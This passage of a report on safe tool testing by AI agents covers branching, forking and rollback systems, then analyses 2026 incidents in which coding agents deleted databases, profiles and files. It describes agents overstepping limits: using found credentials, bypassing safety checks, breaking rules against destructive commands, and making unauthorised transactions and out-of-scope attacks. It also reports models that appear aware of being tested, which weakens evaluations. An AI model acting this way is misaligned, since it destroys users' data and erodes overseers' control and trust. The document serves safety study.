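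A database *branch* starts as a pointer to the original's stored data, and the database then stores only what changes in either version. The agent can delete a million real records in the branch without affecting the original. Rules stored inside the database also run in the branch, so the agent's experiments can reveal effects that nobody wrote into a mock.

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, argue that agents need such branches because the benefits of automation build up slowly, while a single failure can be catastrophic. Branches let an agent try many options without risking the original. But existing databases were not designed for this. None of the five systems they tested completed their benchmark, which repeatedly creates a branch, changes it and checks the result. In one 1,000-step test, Neon completed 3% of the steps because it limits the number of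 simultaneous branches. A version of Dolt completed 17% before the two-hour limit.

A database branch also doesn't copy anything outside the database. In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent loads a database's structure into a Python session and then tries alternatives. If the agent branches only the database, the Python session still holds the old structure. If it branches only the Python session, changes from one experiment affect the others through the shared database. The agent therefore has to copy both at the same moment.

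### Copying a running machine

The most complete copy includes everything on a machine while its programs are running. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, describe a system from November 2026 that makes such copies of a *container*, an isolated environment with its own programs and files. It copies the running processes, their memory, the files and the container's internal network. They call the operation a *live fork*, and it works as follows:

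1. The container runs on top of an ordinary program that imitates the core of the Linux operating system. This program handles every request for memory, files or network access, so it already holds all the information that a copy needs.
2. At the fork, the new branch gets its own set of processes, open files and internal connections. The system marks all existing memory as shared and read-only.
3. When either branch first writes to a shared block of memory (4 KiB), the system copies that block and gives the branch a private version.
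4. Branches share files in the same way until one of them writes to a file.

The usual alternative to forking is to save the program's state to disk and load it into a new copy of the program. Guo, Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using Innovus, a program for designing computer chips. Saving and loading one design took 86.5 seconds, while forking took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds.

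Forking also needs less memory, but the advantage shrinks as the branches change. These are the totals for the smaller design, which needs 5 GB on its own:

| Number of branches | When measured | Restarted from files | Live fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Just after copying | 9.1 GB | 5.8 GB |
| 2 | After checks and edits | 9.9 GB | 6.8 GB |
| 6 | Just after copying | 25.1 GB | 7.5 GB |
| 6 | After checks and edits | 27.9 GB | 12.2 GB |

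This speed matters for finding conditional effects, which can take many probes. For example, 91 random settings would probably cover every short trigger among 20 yes/no facts. At the speeds for the smaller design, making copies for all 91 would take about a minute and a half with live forks and more than two hours from files.

A copy can be made quickly and still behave differently from the original. In a test with another chip-design program, Guo, Zhang and colleagues checked that forked copies gave the same results as freshly started ones. That is good evidence for programs that do all their work inside the container, but it doesn't cover tools that depend on services elsewhere. For `archive`, the container would have to hold the folders, the sharing links and the schedule of deletions. The company that runs the drive could fork all of that, fill up one branch and watch the folder disappear,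 but an agent with an ordinary user account couldn't create the fork.

### Undoing changes in outside services

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tries to include outside services too. The system can save a state, return to it or fork it. It copies files and processes on the agent's own machine, but for outside services it relies on *compensating actions*, which are further calls that reverse earlier ones. None of the four sandbox systems in the paper's comparison can restore the state of outside services.

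All calls to an outside service go through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. The prototype handles only database commands. Before a command changes any rows, the proxy saves the old values, and afterwards it records which rows the command affected. To roll back, it undoes the commands, starting with the most recent. It refuses any command it can't undo. If a service can be restored only by undoing commands, Planarian blocks new forks from using it, because otherwise several branches would be changing the same real data.

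An agent that uses compensation experiments on the real service and cleans up afterwards. Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the agent's part of the service in the meantime, which is often false on a shared drive. Other people may also see a change and act on it before the agent reverses it.

Compensation has another weakness in experiments meant to discover side effects, because reversing a change requires knowing about it. Suppose the agent assigns a laptop in a database, and a hidden rule lowers the user's clearance in another table. If the proxy recorded only the assignment, reversing it could leave the clearance lowered. Restoring a full snapshot reverses every change to the data it covers, including changes nobody noticed, so it would bring back the old clearance if that table were in the snapshot.

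Planarian added 1–3% to the time agents needed for administration and database tasks. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier states scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. These results show that rollback can be useful and needn't add much time, but they don't measure how often it leaves side effects behind.

Rollback can cause new side effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may write a slightly different request the second time, so a payment service treats it as a new payment. An idempotency key would prevent the second payment, but only if the agent stores the key where the rollback won't erase it. Only 27 of the 435 works the paper surveys offer any form of rollback.

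After a rollback, the agent also has to decide what to remember. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restore the environment but keep general lessons from the abandoned attempt. This raised average success on long tasks by up to 6.6 percentage points. They treat observations that depended on undone actions as needing to be checked again. For example, after rolling back a test of `archive`, an agent should remember that archiving breaks links, without assuming that this folder's link is still broken.

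### Classes of reversibility

Some calls are safe to try on the real system because the agent can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi proposed five classes to help agents and their operators identify these calls.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
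| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call reveals information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can reverse | Never act without approval |

A tool's most serious known effect determines its class. Rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, for example when a file editor runs only as a preview. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless it has annotations from a trusted source. An operator can lower some calls to R1 by saving the state beforehand. If the save fails, the call returns to its original class.

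Someone who knows that `archive` deletes folders when storage is full would classify it as R4, but someone relying on the documentation would classify it as R1. The classes are therefore useful for acting on known side effects, but not for discovering them.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted risk classes for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, putting 62% in R0 and 115 of the other 203 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools with suggestions from an AI system. The new rating matched the draft for 75 tools and was higher for 67. They also applied the classes to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. The policy would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run, almost exactly as often as a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

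Their recovery tests are more informative about what can go wrong:

- **Files.** An agent edited a file, and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the other person's work in all four tests. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file alone.
- **Databases.** An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but destroyed the row.
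- **Git.** Undoing a commit made during an unfinished merge restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.
- **Browsers.** Reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

The cases were chosen to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. They do show that a match with the starting state is not enough to establish that recovery succeeded, because the agent may have erased other people's work.

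### Effects that a copy lacks or lets out

An effect is *absent* if the copy doesn't reproduce it, in which case a probe can't reveal it. An effect *escapes* if a probe in the copy changes the real world. The outcome often depends on whether the copy can still reach outside services.

| What a copy can miss | If the copy is cut off | If the copy can reach outside services |
|---|---|---|
| Sent messages | Absent: nobody receives them | Escape: real people receive a test |
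| Payments | Absent: no money moves | Escape: every branch can pay |
| Other people's reactions | Absent | Absent, unless a message escapes and people respond to it |
| Real permissions | Absent if the agent uses a test account with different rights | Actions escape if the copy contains real passwords or keys |
| Real data volumes | Absent from a small test set, present in a full branch | The same for the copy's own data, but heavy use can escape and overload an outside service |
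| Timers | Absent if the copy is deleted before they run out | Escape if an outside service holds the timer or the copy acts on one |
| Services outside the copy | Absent, or replaced by an imitation | Escape: calls change the real service |

Cutting a copy off is safer, but something must then replace the services it can no longer reach. Ang and colleagues suggest versioned interfaces, replayed responses or models that predict what a service would do. Replayed responses can show only what happened before, and using a language model to predict responses brings back the errors that Liu and colleagues measured. Even a carefully built emulation can omit operating conditions. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes tests of a banking system on an imitation of Amazon's cloud that reproduces the services' interfaces but not their delays or traffic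 limits.

People are especially hard to copy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes how simulated users differ from real ones in how they communicate, how much they say at a time and when they ask for clarification. For example, a simulated colleague might politely report a broken link, while a real one might say nothing and send the client an outdated contract.

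An agent can draw the wrong conclusions if its permissions in the copy differ from those in the real system. If it has an administrator's account in the copy, it might restore a deleted folder and conclude that deletion is reversible, although its real account can't restore anything. If it has fewer rights in the copy, it might conclude that `archive` can't affect other teams' folders, although it can when run from the real account.

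### From a clean copy to a first real use

A clean result in a sandbox shows only that none of the effects the agent checked for occurred in that copy, with that version of the tool, that data, those permissions and that much time. Evidence of harm can be stronger. If `archive` breaks a link in a fork of the real server, it will almost certainly do so on the server as well, though a broken link in a language model's imitation of the server may just be an error in the imitation.

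After a clean result, it is reasonable for the agent to try the tool once on the real system, in a way that limits the possible damage. With `archive`, it could do the following:

1. Write down what the copy suggests will happen to the folder, its links, its permissions and the free space.
2. Create a folder of worthless files on the real drive and share it with a second account that the user controls.
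3. Archive only that folder, then check every item on the list from both accounts.
4. Stop if anything differs from the prediction, and find out what the copy lacked.
5. If everything matches, move on to a few real folders, with backups elsewhere.

A single real use usually reveals differences between the copy and the real system that affect every call, such as a missing permission, but it can easily miss occasional ones. If the copy is wrong about one folder in ten, the first real use has only a 10% chance of revealing the error, and the agent would need 29 independent uses for a 95% chance. The agent can improve its chances by choosing folders that differ in ways the copy may not have reproduced, such as a very large folder or one that another team owns.

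With payment and messaging tools, an agent could start by making a very small transfer between the user's own accounts or sending an email to the user's own address. Both are irreversible in the sense of R4 if outsiders see them, so the agent should ask first. These tests also don't show how a stranger would react.

If storage was never full during these first uses, the agent can refuse to archive anything when there is less free space than in its tests. It can't rule out a delayed deletion in the same way, so it should keep the backups longer than any delay it considers plausible.

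## Incidents in which agents misjudged what a tool would do

In 2026, several developers reported that a coding agent had deleted their files or databases during routine work. In the four cases below, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models ran a deletion that they apparently expected to be harmless. Only one of the agents was running a test, and that test caused the damage.

### PocketOS: a database and its backups

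PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS founder Jer Crane in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

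SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) quotes an agent that deleted a live database and its backups with one call. The agent wrote afterward that it had "guessed that deleting a staging volume would be scoped to staging only", but the volume held both. It used an API token (a digital key) that it had found in an unrelated file and that permitted any action, including deletion. It sent the request to an older Railway address that lacked the safety check in newer tools. The agent did all this in nine seconds, although its rules told it never to run destructive commands unless asked.

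PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Crane began to rebuild the data from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded the same weekend. His team restored the data in about an hour from disaster backups on separate storage, and he fixed the older address. Railway confirmed the restoration to Live Science. The provider could therefore undo the deletion, although the agent and Crane could not.

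A read-only request for the volume's details would probably have shown that the live database was using it. If the agent had created an empty volume, backed it up and deleted it, it could have learned that deleting a volume also deletes its backups and that the older address doesn't require confirmation, but not what was on the original volume.

### A profile folder mistaken for a backup

In early August, a developer on Reddit described asking Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent made the backup, decided it was in the wrong place, and deleted what it took to be the misplaced copy. The folder it deleted was the developer's actual profile, which holds a user's documents and settings.

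Two ways of writing the same location seem to have confused the agent. Windows calls the folder that contains user profiles `C:\Users\`, but a Unix-style shell on Windows calls it `/c/Users/`. Tom's Hardware suggests the agent expected the first form and mistook the second for a temporary backup. The agent then ran `rm -rf`, a Unix command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and wrote "Sorry, typo." The developer's post says the agent wiped the "entire drive", but the command in the report names only the profile folder. It is unclear whether the developer recovered anything.

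The agent could have checked whether `/c/Users/` and `C:\Users\` were the same folder by creating an empty file under the first path and looking for it under the second. This would have worked better than listing the folder's contents, which might not have prevented the mistake because a good backup contains the same files as the original.

### A safety test that deleted a home folder

Later that month, the developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents filling his disk with temporary files. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude Fable for a system that would give each agent its own part of the temporary folder, `/tmp`, and clear it automatically. Fable wrote a script to check which agents were still running, so that the system wouldn't delete files in use. When Guillemot said the script seemed too complicated, Fable started an unrequested adversarial review of its own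 design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, which switched the work first to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 noticed that clearing `/tmp` could delete data elsewhere if the folder contained a *symbolic link*, a pointer to another file or folder. The agent therefore wrote a deletion script that was supposed to reject anything outside `/tmp`. To prove that the script worked, the agent ran it on Guillemot's home folder, and the script deleted the folder. Guillemot adds that the script could delete anything except `/tmp`, so his machine was left with the junk he had wanted to remove and the agents' session logs.

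Guillemot says only that the script didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the failure to a "variable collision". This usually means two parts of a program use the same variable name, so one overwrites the other's value. A script with this fault can check one path and then delete another. The article also suggests that switching to an older model may have contributed, but this is only a guess unless the test is repeated on the newer models.

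Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the agent had full access to the machine and no sandbox. It tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can happen, for example, if the change applies to only one command and the deletion is in the next. Printing `$HOME` immediately before the deletion, in the same command, would reveal the problem.

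Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion removed 700 GB, including a week's work. Many of Guillemot's files were on GitHub, an online service for storing code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pieced others together from fragments in several places on the disk.

Asking the script to delete the home folder tested whether the protection worked, but the test was safe only if the protection worked, and the agent didn't know whether it would. The robot learner OHCAM also chooses its tests without regard to what they might break.

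The agent could have replaced the deletion command with one that printed the path it was about to delete. It could also have created a folder outside `/tmp` containing one worthless file and run the script on that folder. This second test would still have been risky, because if the faulty variable was the one that holds the home folder's location, the script might have deleted the home folder whichever target the agent named. Running the script in a container with nothing valuable in it would have avoided that risk.

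### Links that led out of a test folder

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The agent's task was to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, and it completed most of the work. It deleted the files while rebuilding a test environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

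The test environment contained *junctions*, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another one. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, so it apparently expected to delete files only within the test environment. Instead, it deleted live files through the junctions. It also damaged the project's Git repository, and the earlier versions of the files stored there could not be recovered. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

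An ordinary Windows directory listing marks junctions, so checking the listing would probably have been enough if the agent had known what the label meant. The agent could also have tested the effect by making two scratch folders, putting a junction to the second inside the first, deleting the first, and checking whether the files in the second were still there. A test on a scratch folder without a junction would have shown no problem, because the effect occurs only when a junction is present. A month earlier, Opus 4.8 had spotted the same kind of danger in Guillemot's `/tmp`, so these models can recognise the general problem.

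### Wrong about the tool, the target or the request

An agent can be wrong about what a command does or what the command will act on. It can also do something the user never asked for, whether or not its beliefs are correct. The four incidents involve different combinations of these faults.

| Incident | Wrong belief about the tool | Wrong belief about the target | Beyond the request |
|---|---|---|---|
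| PocketOS | Possibly that the call could affect only staging | Probably that the volume belonged to staging | Yes: nobody requested the deletion or gave the agent that token for it |
| Profile folder | None apparent | That the folder was a misplaced backup | Partly: the developer asked for a backup, and the agent added a clean-up |
| Home folder | That the script would reject the home folder | None: the agent chose the home folder deliberately | Partly: testing is normal, but Guillemot hadn't requested the review |
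| 48,000 files | That the deletion would stay in the test environment | That the junctions were ordinary folders | Not in its aim: rebuilding the test environment was part of the work |

More practice with deletion commands wouldn't have saved the profile folder, because `rm -rf` did what its documentation describes. An agent with a perfect action model will still make a wrong prediction if it has mistaken one folder for another. In the PocketOS and profile folder incidents, the agent needed to identify the target correctly. Testing the tool on worthless data would have helped most in the incidents involving the home folder and the junctions.

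The PocketOS agent's phrase about deletion being "scoped to staging" could mean two things. If the agent thought the volume belonged to staging, it should have looked up the volume. If it thought a call made during staging work could affect only staging, it was wrong about the token and should have checked the token's permissions. Either check could have prevented the loss, but only if the agent had stopped when it saw the result.

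Better knowledge may not prevent an agent from overstepping a request. In its June assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive when it takes them. Preventing such actions requires changing what the agent is willing or able to do, for example by giving it an access token that can't delete anything.

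### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

After the database disappeared, Crane asked the agent what had happened. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive action without being asked. News reports called this a confession. Live Science points out that a language model produces such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far, and that agents can be sycophantic.

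By the time Crane asked, the conversation probably contained the commands, the outcome and his complaint. Another model that had no part in the deletion could have read the same record and written much the same apology. The apology is therefore weak evidence of what the agent was computing when it made the call. "Sorry, typo" is even less informative, since mistaking one folder for another is not a typing error.

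In the table above, the belief attributed to the PocketOS agent comes mainly from its own explanation, and the one attributed to the profile agent is a journalist's reconstruction, so both are plausible guesses. The location of the token, the missing safety check and the shared storage for backups are more certain, because people could examine them without relying on the agent.

A better source is the session log, including any reasoning the model wrote before the call. If an agent writes "this volume is only used by staging" and then deletes it, investigators can see what the agent claimed before the outcome was known. The log may still be incomplete, since a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its choice.

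### Why the incidents give no rate

The evidence behind the four stories is uneven. PocketOS's founder is named, and its provider confirmed the recovery. Guillemot published his account under his own name. The other two stories come from Reddit posts, one of which has since been deleted. SC Media UK's article cites TechRadar's, so the two articles aren't independent confirmation.

People don't post on Reddit when an agent checks a path and deletes the right folder, so we don't know how many deletions went well. Without that number, the four incidents could come from a tool that fails once in a thousand deletions or once in a hundred million. All four involved Claude models, but that also depends on which tools developers use and which stories spread, so it doesn't show that these models are more dangerous than others. OpenAI has also reported deleted home folders, which further weakens that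 conclusion.

Dramatic stories are also a biased sample of side effects, and we can learn little from them about effects that are hidden or delayed. A missing database is obvious within minutes, and its owner can usually find the command that deleted it. If an agent broke forty sharing links, some colleagues might never notice, and those who did might blame a technical fault.

Early reports can also exaggerate the harm. Crane's first posts described a company reconstructing its bookings by hand, but Live Science later updated its article to include Railway's statement that it had restored the data. Anyone who read only the first version would have counted the data loss as permanent.

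### OpenAI's workplace tests

Developers can estimate how often agents make these mistakes by giving many agents the same kinds of task. They publish some results in *system cards*, reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes tests in simulated workplaces with messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks include ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions to invite mistakes, but each has a safe solution.

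OpenAI ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions about when an agent must stop for the user's approval, for example before some purchases and messages. Users get the policy by default. The comparison models come from the previous family, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces as Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper model), and Luna (the fastest and cheapest).

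| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

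A policy telling models to ask first reduced the rate of destructive actions from 2.4% of cases to 0.0% for each of the older models, Terra and Luna. This removed nearly all the destructive actions that this test could detect in them. Astra took no destructive actions even without the policy.

A model with a measured rate of 0.0% could still do harm. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't use the 3/*n* rule to work out how high the true rate could be. The tests are harder than most office work, so the older models' rates probably overstate how often they would do damage in normal use.

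The policy works only if an agent recognises that a call needs approval. An agent that mistakes the user's profile for a leftover backup might consider the deletion too trivial to mention. A rule that covers every deletion would remove the need for that judgment, but an agent may not follow it. The agent at PocketOS broke a rule against unrequested destructive commands.

### Replaying real coding sessions

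OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave when OpenAI employees used it for coding. It took 54,218 past tasks from internal use of Codex and removed the final turn of each conversation. Then it had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each write a new final turn, including any tool calls. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and could run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace to make the responses more accurate.

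An automated monitor rated each result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
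| Tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |

Astra's rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would get about six flags daily. Level 3 also includes disabling monitoring, evading security controls and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so most of these flags would not be for deletions. None of the four examples OpenAI gives for Astra is a deletion. In one, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. The PocketOS agent also used a token it had come across during other work. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol was, although serious flags overall fell by 53%.

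The simulation is better at showing what an agent tries to do than what a real tool would do in response. Liu and colleagues found that language models imitating tools often miss changes to the state, so a simulated deletion might stay inside a test folder when the real one would have followed a junction out of it. The monitor also judges behaviour from the agent's written reasoning. If an agent sincerely believed it was deleting a temporary folder, both the simulated result and its reasoning could make it look careful.

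OpenAI tested how realistic the simulation was by having a model try to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. The model picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI says its internal work differs from its customers' work, so it treats the results as evidence about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

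### Stating the limits of a task

The same OpenAI card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute that show how much an explicit limit can matter. Astra had to solve difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, Astra carried out out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%), including contributing malicious code to simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

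Astra mentioned the limits of the task in its reasoning in every run of a subset chosen because such behaviour was more likely there. It often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). Misjudging a tool can't explain these attacks, and learning more about the tool's effects wouldn't have prevented them.

### When an agent suspects a test

A rate measured in a test is useful only if agents behave the same way in real work. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. On the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check can't rule out that a model suspected a test without writing it down.

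A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results either way. OpenAI notes that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is grading it, or carelessly because it thinks nothing in the environment is real. A model that thinks a database is fake has no obvious reason to check for backups before deleting it.

Anthropic has used two tests specifically for destructive actions, both described in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview. One runs on a synthetic backend, an artificial version of the systems behind an application. The other resamples sessions from Claude Code, and should be closer to ordinary use because it starts from real work that people gave an agent.

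Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity for unspoken awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In cheema's view, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audits cover many kinds of behaviour, so the 43% does not apply specifically to deletion tests. Comparing the same deletion task with and without signs that it was a test would show how far the measured rates can be trusted.
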